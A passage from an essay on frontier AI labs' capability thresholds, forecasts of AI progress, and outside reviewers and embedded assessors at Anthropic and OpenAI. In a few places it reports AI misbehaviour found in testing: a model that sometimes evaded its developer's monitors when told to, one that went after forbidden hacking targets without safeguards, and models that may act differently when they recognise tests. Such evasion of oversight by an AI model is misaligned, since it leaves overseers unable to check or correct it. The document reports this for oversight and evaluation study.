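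Before it had proof, OpenAI announced that its model might have crossed the threshold, and it delayed valuable work even though denying the crossing would have been convenient. That counts against the view that a lab will always find its model just below the threshold.

The consequences of the ruling are less reassuring, because OpenAI also set the conditions for continuing. The 2025 framework specified security practices for High models but left the Critical standard for later. The company wrote the new requirements while it was preparing Astra for release. It restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before announcing that Astra had crossed the threshold. Two days after the announcement, and 27 days after the first public warning, it released the model widely, with its most advanced hacking abilities restricted to a smaller group.

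OpenAI had evidence that the safeguards worked. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden hacking help, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual protections went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. The safeguards may still have been good enough, but the people who judged them adequate worked for the company that was waiting to launch the model.

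One of OpenAI's forecasts about itself also proved wrong. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, but it did not do so. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework in mid-August 2026, and on 1 September OpenAI applied the April 2025 version to Astra. The monthly forecasts that OpenAI had dropped were meant to prevent this kind of surprise. The old Preparedness team may not have foreseen Astra, but the 2023 rules would have required someone to try and to report to the board.

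### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson, one of the people closest to OpenAI's launch decisions, left the company a month after the release. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". He thought rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, and he blamed the culture more than missing rules.

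OpenAI calls its method iterative deployment: it releases models, looks for problems and improves its guardrails. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. He wanted the rigour of a nuclear plant. Engineers in safety-critical industries assume that any single protection can fail and put others behind it, and Robinson argued that OpenAI lacks this redundancy. The company replied that it continues to improve its safety and security measures. (TechCrunch reported no connection between his resignation and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers.)

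Robinson had just resigned from OpenAI when he wrote his criticism, but he had spent three and a half years there, much of it assembling the evidence that the company showed the public. His argument is strongest for mistakes that are rare and severe. A company can learn a great deal by trial and error about failures that happen every week and can be repaired, but forecasters can learn very little that way about an event that has never happened, and its first occurrence may be catastrophic. OpenAI's reply doesn't really address this point, because it relies on continual improvement, the method he was criticising. The delays to Astra are a better answer, since they came before the release.

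To apply his idea to its decision chain, OpenAI would need a second group that runs its own tests and makes its own forecast. Another executive reading the first group's report would not add redundancy in the engineering sense, as the 5.1% in the earlier example shows.

### Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind builds a short-range forecast into its capability tests. Its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024 and revised twice in 2025, sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. Staff design early-warning evaluations for these levels with an alert threshold, a score at which a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests.

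If L is the score that corresponds to the dangerous level and g is the most that models are likely to gain before the next test, the alert threshold A should be no higher than

A = L − g

If L is 80 and models gain up to 15 points between tests, the alert should go off at 65. If progress speeds up and the gain is 25 points, a score of 60 will raise no alert but will climb to 85 before the next test. The alert is therefore only as reliable as the forecast of g. Google DeepMind recognised this in its February 2025 version, saying it might test more often or adjust the alert thresholds if the rate of progress made its safety buffer inadequate. The arrangement resembles Anthropic's old sixfold buffer, but an alert triggers a review and does not by itself stop training.

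When a model reaches an alert threshold, staff assess how close it is to the dangerous level and write a response plan. Under the February 2025 version of the framework, internal bodies review and approve the plan. These might include Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Outside experts may contribute to the analysis, but they do not rule on it. OpenAI names a final decision-maker, but Google DeepMind's framework does not specify which council would decide a particular case or what happens if two of them disagree.

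In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for its first cybersecurity level, which concerns substantial help with high-impact attacks, but had not reached the level itself. Google thought revisions of the model might reach the level over the next few months, so it tested more often and sped up its work on protections. In November 2025, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, had also passed the alert threshold without reaching the level.

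The alert served its purpose by letting staff admit that a model was getting close without having to decide whether it was dangerous. The admission had few consequences, so they had little reason to avoid it. As a forecast, the alert has the same weakness as OpenAI's warnings, because "possible" is correct whether or not a model goes on to reach the level. If an alert stays on for months and no one declares a crossing, the threshold may have been cautious, as intended, or the people who rule on the higher level may have become too strict about what counts as a crossing. Google could help readers tell these explanations apart by publishing, with each alert, the probability that a model will reach the level by a certain date.

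### The capability index

In October 2026 Google DeepMind also published evidence about the general pace of AI progress. The company needs to measure that pace because its framework includes a level for models whose use makes AI progress substantially faster than in the past. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) that the company had found no significant speed-up. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

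One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google DeepMind credited this to more computing power and more organisational investment rather than to AI improving AI.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

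Both statements can be true. As with Anthropic's revised threshold for AI research, a steady pace can hide growing dependence on AI if people working without it would have slowed down. The interview also came later, so Kavukcuoglu may have had newer models in mind.

The two statements were also made to different audiences. Reporting "no significant speed-up" in a discussion of safety suggests that a threshold is still some way off, while crediting AI in an interview about how quickly the lab releases its models makes the lab sound further ahead. Both statements could be true even if the company's interests shaped what each one emphasized.

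Outsiders can check some of this by comparing Google's models with others on public benchmarks, as Epoch AI does with its own index, on which progress accelerated in 2024. That acceleration does not refute the steady trend on Google DeepMind's index, because Epoch's index covers many companies rather than a single lab, and the choice of tests can change the shape of either curve. But if Google published the tests in its index, their weights and each model's scores, anyone could recompute the trend and see whether it stays steady with different tests. Readers would also need to know what one point on the index means, because equal increases in score may not reflect equal increases in ability.

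The explanation for Argon can be tested by plotting the scores against compute. A model that is above the trend over time can still be exactly on the trend for compute, because the company used more compute for it. If compute was the main cause, the graph should therefore remove most of the surprise. Google could publish it with the compute figures rescaled, so that competitors could see the shape of the curve but not how much hardware was used. Organisational investment is harder to test, because it has no obvious unit and a company can usually point to some after a good result.

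The 88% figure is the hardest to check because a person can steer a change by writing one sentence of instruction before an AI produces a thousand lines, or by rewriting half of those lines. To check it, an outsider would need a random sample of changes and a fixed rule for classifying them. Even then, the share of changes that involve a human would not measure how much slower the work would go without AI.

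The index would be most informative if Google DeepMind used it to forecast. Before training its next large model, the company could register the score it expects given the planned compute, with a range, and how far above that range the model would have to score before it would suspect that AI was speeding up the research. Registering this early matters because an explanation given after the score is known, as Argon's was, can fit almost any score. The company could also compare its forecast with the ones it has commissioned from outsiders.

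## Forecasts by people outside the labs

For *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Google DeepMind commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to predict when models would score highly on tests of persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (whether a model can spread and sustain itself) and self-reasoning (whether it can reason about and change its own set-up). Their median dates ranged from 2025 to 2029, depending on the ability. Phuong and colleagues also ran the tests on the company's Gemini 1.0 models.

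For hacking, the early part of that range looks about right. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its cybersecurity alert threshold, and in September 2026 OpenAI declared that Astra met its Critical threshold. But both companies relied on other tests, so their findings can't show whether the forecasts were accurate. To check that, Google DeepMind would have to run the 2024 tests on each later model and publish the results. The forecasters gained nothing from a launch, but they were only partly independent because the company had designed the tests whose results they were forecasting.

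Outsiders have a longer record on general AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity with 169 subject experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record, mostly in contests on geopolitical questions). The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have resolved. Four concerned AI, three on benchmarks and one on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what actually happened, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, those probabilities give Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

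The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. They expected too much of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they weren't simply sceptical of new technology. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Their median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it did not clearly beat the trend either. A company that wants a disinterested forecast of a benchmark score could start with a trend line, which takes almost no work to produce.

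### Opposite errors about biology

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, relates more directly to the decisions that labs make. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or at 1.5% if AI models matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

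Most participants thought models would not do this until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

The experts had therefore predicted that the ability would arrive more than five years later than it did, and they thought it would multiply the risk by five. Their error was in the reassuring direction even though they included university biologists and think-tank researchers, who had no model to launch. Anyone who scheduled safeguards by their dates would have put them in place too late. In a scenario where AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert thought that protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders would together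 cut the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%.

In a later study, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results.

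| Share completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the least accurate forecasts. But there were only 17 of them, and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. The trial result is also uncertain, because its percentages correspond to about five people succeeding without AI and four with it. A trial with so few successes could easily have missed a modest benefit.

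These forecasters made their predictions after o3's virology score was public, and some may have overcorrected. A model can also give excellent written advice to someone who still can't carry it out. The error about the laboratory trial is probably the more relevant of the two for a threshold decision, because OpenAI's High level for biology and Anthropic's lower weapons threshold both concern real help to people with basic training. Forecasting such decisions requires knowing how well a test score translates into laboratory success, and neither biologists nor superforecasters had a good estimate of that.

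After seeing the results, the forecasters gave a median prediction of 7% for the AI group if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. A repeat would test whether they drew the right conclusion from the first trial.

### The expert panel

Since June 2025 the institute has also surveyed a standing panel every month. Its 339 experts include leading computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

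Several of the forecasts already look much too slow. The median expert expected models to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%, on FrontierMath, a set of math problems that might each take a doctoral student days. Models reached 94% in September 2026. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026, though formally validating the result could take several years.

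In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than predicted. A commenter pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and one lucky solution would have moved the score by almost seven points.

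The panel's forecasts have been catching up with AI progress. In spring 2026, members forecast METR's 80% time horizon. This is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest horizon was then 1.5 hours, and experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters, who had been the most pessimistic group about AI benchmarks in 2022, expected an eight-hour horizon by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

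The panel also allows a rough test of whether working in the industry changes a forecast. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences among computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. Private information and a financial stake would both tend to push forecasts upward, so if either had a large effect on these questions, the industry group's forecasts should have been higher. But that group is broader than the frontier labs, and no product launch depended on the answers. The leaders of the labs were predicting human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, while the average panelist gave only a 23% chance to the rapid-progress scenario for 2030 that came closest to some of the leaders' claims.

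### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were fairly accurate, though slightly too optimistic. Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, also scored his own forecasts.

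Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most forecasters did, but models scored 40% at the end of 2025 and later jumped to 94%. He did worse on famous open problems, giving AI a 7% chance of solving one like the Millennium problems by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for such a solution was about 2054.

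Todd gives two reasons for his errors, neither of which involves dishonesty. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster trend of the previous year would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On a test where progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees only a two-point improvement will expect similarly small gains over the next two years.

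Todd's verdict on the company leaders is less precise than the figures for the panel. He says that events they predicted within six months tended to happen in six to 18 months. That is accurate enough for following the general direction of AI, but someone relying on these predictions to set a launch date or a deadline for safeguards could be off by a factor of three. Leaders also make many of their predictions in interviews and essays, without a probability or an agreed test, so the scorer has to decide which statements count and what they meant. Outsiders did get some things right. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

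Another group of outsiders did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey that 421 people answered around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every human task better and more cheaply by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Their forecast for a benchmark on repairing real software was 88%, seven points too high. They were 20 points too low on a cybersecurity benchmark, and their revenue forecast was barely half of what the labs actually earned. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been too optimistic on almost every benchmark. These results suggest that outsiders don't always underestimate progress and that their accuracy varies considerably between groups.

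### Forecasts of OpenAI's own rulings

The 421 forecasters also answered four questions about whether OpenAI would raise the risk levels it assigned to its models under the 2023 version of its Preparedness Framework. These questions are more closely related to threshold decisions than anything in Todd's comparison.

| Question for 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
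| Cybersecurity: low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons: medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy: low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion: medium to high | 40% | None | None |

The three resolved questions give an average score of 0.26, about what the forecasters would have earned by answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill. The persuasion question has no answer because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025. A company can therefore void an outsider's forecast about its models by revising its policy, even if it has never seen the forecast.

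Some respondents gave low probabilities because they expected OpenAI to underreport dangerous abilities. Epoch AI thinks they overestimated OpenAI's incentive to do so, though it thinks the larger error on weapons was underestimating how much models could help non-experts. Outsiders can also lose accuracy by assuming the worst about a company's motives. But the High level in biology doesn't prove that OpenAI had measured a dangerous ability, since OpenAI first applied it as a precaution.

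Questions like these combine two forecasts, one about the model and one about the company:

P(company says yes) = P(crossed) × P(says yes if crossed) + P(not crossed) × P(says yes if not crossed)

Suppose one forecaster thinks the chance of a crossing is 30% and trusts the company to rule correctly. Another thinks the chance is 50%, but that the company would admit a crossing only 60% of the time and would never raise a false alarm. Both report a 30% chance that the company will rule that the model crossed, the second because 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. They disagree about the danger and about the company's honesty, and scoring them on the ruling can't show which is right. A better survey would ask separately for the chance of a crossing and the chance that the company would admit one, and have someone outside the company decide whether the model had crossed.

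### Are insiders more honest?

People inside the labs predicted the pace of progress better than most outsiders did. Todd's ranking is not enough reason to trust them over outsiders, though, because an insider could have been accurate on these questions without being honest.

Lab staff's forecasts differ from outsiders' partly because lab staff have more information. Cotra registered her forecasts on 13 December 2024. About a week later, OpenAI announced o3, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from about 2% to about 24%. Anyone at OpenAI who had seen those results before the announcement could have made a better forecast than she did without better judgement or more candour. Lab staff also know how much computing power their company has bought, which training methods are working and how fast revenue is growing.

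Labs' commercial incentive to exaggerate also happened to improve their forecasting records, because exaggeration can help when progress beats nearly everyone's expectations. Suppose a lab's chief executive privately expects next year's model to score 60% on a benchmark but tells investors 80%, and the model scores 85%. The executive looks like a better forecaster than if he had told the truth, and an outsider who honestly forecast 40% looks foolish.

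The same executive has reason to forecast too low when the forecast could affect a threshold decision, but Todd's comparison would not show that bias. Almost everything in it concerned benchmarks, revenue, mathematics or the economy, where a high forecast did not oblige any company to delay a model. The pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic applied to rulings on particular models, and a good record on FrontierMath is very weak evidence of how people behave under that pressure.

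The outsiders' poor record doesn't settle the matter either, because they had less information. On the virology test, they would have given false reassurance even though they had nothing to gain from it. A company that replaced its internal forecasters with outsiders who had read only public documents might remove a bias but get worse forecasts.

### Separating information from motive

Most of the evidence compares insiders, who have both private information and a stake in the outcome, with outsiders, who have neither, so it can't show which of the two differences matters. Showing that would require comparing forecasters who differ in only one of them. In this invented example, 40% of the models turn out to cross a threshold, and each figure is a group's average forecast.

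| | Public information only | Internal test results as well |
|---|---|---|
| No stake in the launch | 25% | 38% |
| Stake in the launch | 12% | 25% |

Here, internal information raises the average forecast by 13 points, and a stake in the release lowers it by the same amount. If researchers surveyed only company staff and ordinary outsiders, they would find both groups at 25% and might conclude that neither information nor motive mattered. The most valuable group is the one in the top right, who know what the staff know but gain nothing from a release.

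The dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold allows a very small comparison of this kind. Most of the relevant researchers at METR, who had private data but no model to launch, leaned toward the same view as Anthropic's researchers, while Cotra, who lacked that data, disagreed. This suggests that the disagreement came more from differences in information than from motive. But this is only one question, METR's staff had seen evidence from Anthropic, and METR still considered a crossing of the threshold plausible.

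Companies could collect better data without new technology. Before each round of testing, the same employees could forecast results on both general benchmarks and the tests that inform a threshold decision. Better information should make both sets of forecasts more accurate, whereas a commercial bias should raise the benchmark forecasts and lower the threshold ones. Outsiders with the same documents and staff with different amounts of company stock would answer the same questions. Forecasts of numerical scores would reveal a bias sooner than forecasts of whether a model will cross a threshold. If a group's errors typically vary by about 10 points, an average bias of 5 points becomes distinguishable from chance after roughly 16 independent questions. The scores would have to come from testers with no stake in them.

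A company could also ask employees for one forecast before they learn what a high result would trigger, and another afterwards. The evidence about the model would be the same, so a consistent drop would suggest that a wish to avoid those consequences had influenced the second forecast. Most people who work on safety at a lab already know what the thresholds trigger, so the comparison would work better with new tests than with familiar ones.

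Outsiders tend to lose some independence when a company gives them more information. The company chooses what to show them, may require secrecy, and can refuse to invite them back. Outsiders who rely on public sources avoid these pressures, but they learned about o3 at the same time as everyone else. For forecasts of threshold decisions, the evidence favours giving up some independence to get internal test results, provided that outsiders record their forecasts before the company decides and can publish them afterwards.

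AI forecasters may make that exchange easier. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in 2026, reports results from a benchmark of forecasting skill. Superforecasters on the expert panel had expected AI to beat the human baseline by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2033. Before this result, Good Judgment warned in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where AI has an advantage, and that the human baseline dates from 2024. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, but its caution matters here because threshold decisions involve sparse data and much judgement.

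In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Alexander considers it an open question whether AI can make good conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely one event is if another happens. Labs need many of these forecasts, for example to estimate how likely misuse is if they release a model with given safeguards.

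An AI forecaster could also show more clearly than people can how much a lab's internal test results add to a forecast. The lab could run the same system twice, once with public evidence and once with its internal results, and compare the answers. A person who has seen the internal results can't forget them. The system would own no shares, but a lab that used its own model would be relying on something it had trained, and one that used a competitor's service would have to send that competitor confidential test results. The lab could avoid both problems by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, though the best of these models are some months behind the frontier.

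## Outside reviewers at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outsiders who want to see a lab's internal results have to accept the lab's terms. In 2026 Anthropic set terms for organisations that review its Risk Reports, and OpenAI set terms for embedded assessors, who work temporarily inside the company with access to its internal systems. These terms determine what outsiders may examine, which employees they can talk to, and how much the public hears afterwards.

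### When Anthropic must ask for a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, requires an outside review of a Risk Report only if the company has concluded that a model in the report crosses its threshold for automated AI research and the public version is "significantly redacted". A report is significantly redacted if the cuts remove so much important information that someone reading only the public version could not judge whether they agree with its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that a report is significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can object if they think the company has cut too much.

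Under this rule, a reviewer may look at the evidence and correct Anthropic if it wrongly decides that a model has crossed the threshold. But the rule does not require a review if Anthropic wrongly decides that the model has not crossed it, which is the more dangerous error and the one a company is more tempted to make before a launch.

Anthropic's November statement to investors makes the condition harder to apply, because the statement was based on future models, while the review rule refers to a model that crosses the threshold. It is unclear whether the next Risk Report on existing models would need a review.

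The Trust can get around this problem because, since version 3.2 (April 2026), it can request a review of all or part of a Risk Report, whatever Anthropic has concluded about the threshold. It must also approve the company's choice of reviewers. This is an improvement, because otherwise executives could pick a reviewer they expected to be lenient. But the Trust has to choose to request a review, and it may ask for a private one, from which the public would learn nothing.

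Reviewers must know how to test for dangerous abilities and how such tests can mislead. The policy disqualifies reviewers who have financial interests in the company or close personal ties, which it lists as family relationships, romantic relationships and shared living arrangements.

Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks them for public comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report and any release plans that depend on it. Reviewers may persuade them to change their decision but cannot delay it. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, which would matter most when their approval is required.

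Reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, which key claims they disagree with and how the company could reduce the risks. They also assess the redactions, including whether any of the hidden material is relevant to their disagreements, so readers can learn when a dispute depends on evidence they can't see. Anthropic may withhold information from reviewers only to comply with the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers must keep confidential information secret but are otherwise free to publish, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

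Since July, Anthropic has also been able to divide a report among several reviewers, as long as at least one of them sees each section. This makes sense for specialised subjects, since few organisations understand both virology and the automation of AI research. But it could mean that no outsider reads the whole report, even though judging the overall level of risk requires all of it.

### What the reviews have changed

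Outsiders reviewed Anthropic's February and August Risk Reports, although outside review was not required because the company had not concluded that any of the models had crossed the research threshold. METR disputed parts of both reports, and MCNAIR separately reviewed the biology ruling on Claude Mythos 5.1.

METR disagreed mostly about the strength of the evidence and the position of the threshold, and less about whether the models were dangerous at the time. A company with a stake in the outcome is most likely to give itself the benefit of the doubt on the first two questions, so the reviews were useful even where METR agreed with the overall conclusion.

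It is harder to say what Anthropic changed as a result. METR's doubts may have contributed to its decision to amend the prospectus, but its legal duties to investors may have too. METR's separate assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, had a clearer effect on public debate. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies were to recursive self-improvement, and that some people called for new regulation.

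The reviews also came late. Anthropic assessed its models for the August report in mid-July, and METR published its review about 16 weeks later. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 before the review came out and issued the system card for its next model four days after. A review this late can improve the next Risk Report but can't inform the decision to release the models it covers.

### From finished models to embedded assessors

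Until recently, outside testers mostly worked with a model that was nearly ready for release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. Some organisations ran their own tests on early checkpoints, sometimes on versions without the usual safeguards. Others reviewed OpenAI's methods. Before the company released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, reviewers examined how it had tried to train them to be as dangerous as possible. OpenAI changed the procedure in response to their criticism, and published which recommendations it had accepted and why it had rejected the rest. Individual experts tried out biological scenarios and judged how much a model would help a novice.

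OpenAI controlled what these testers could publish. Contract excerpts it released required testers to get written approval before publishing and classed anything they discovered by using an unreleased model as confidential. The contract terms were also confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and several testers published critical work. But under such a contract, a reader might never learn that OpenAI had refused a tester something important.

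Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint also comes too late. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, gives three reasons. A company may use a model internally long before selling it, and some of the worst failures could happen then. The risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't examine just by sending a model questions. And a model may recognise that it's being tested and behave differently.

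The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 supports the argument. Apollo Research had assessed one of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the system card that OpenAI published on 9 July. Apollo tested the model, including some pre-release checkpoints, for deception and sabotage. It says that the problem arose much earlier in development and that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught it.

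In September 2026, leaders of frontier companies called for slower development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. According to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September, calling it "employee-like access". Both phrases are imprecise because employees at a frontier lab don't all have the same access. A new engineer may see far less than the head of a research team.

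At the end of September, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might "not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the company's decisions. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by a developer. Without a specific claim to test, an assessor could spend months inside a company without checking anything that matters to a release.

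### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said they would have access to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needed.

| Assessor | Subject | Scope of the work |
|---|---|---|
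| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Researchers analyse the model's internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
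| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

Apollo's assessment follows its own proposal most closely. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages models to subvert the controls on them, whether tests can draw out such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI promised to give Apollo selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, and records of flagged behaviour, and to let it talk with researchers.

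Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the conditions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and testing runs, and documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can also run some of their own tests and ask for more access during the pilot, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions.

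The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. For the Transluce pilot, OpenAI supplies the devices and a temporary workspace. It must approve each participant and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company needs some control over who handles its most sensitive files, but it could also use that control to keep out a well-informed critic.

If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first raises the issue with its contact there. It can then appeal to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can approach the committee directly if that fails. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings, so executives who want a release cannot keep a bad result from the people who oversee them.

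**Conversations with employees.** Apollo may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. NPR reports that if anyone else contacts the assessors, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before continuing the conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

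OpenAI's protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period normally stops people from moving straight between an assessor and the company it assesses, so that assessors aren't tempted to write a lenient report in the hope of a job there. A whole organisation can also have a conflict. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He thinks Goodfire's part of the pilot looks much like contract work. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence of its independence, but OpenAI's reported interest in buying it makes their relationship unusual.

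**Payment.** Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing and on-site costs. Under its 2025 practice, OpenAI offered to pay all outside assessors, though some declined. OpenAI said that payment never depended on the results. Even so, an assessor who relies on the company for future work has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Auditors in other industries have the same problem.

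**Publication.** Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has similar terms, and says that OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is the most damaging, because the strongest models are often internal and capability predictions are supposed to anticipate their abilities.

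The biggest change from the 2025 contracts is that assessors can describe the limits on their own work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. If an assessor asks for ten sets of records and gets six, readers will know about the other four, so the company has to consider how a refusal will look. The public still doesn't get the missing evidence.

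### Whether the pilot meets the pledge

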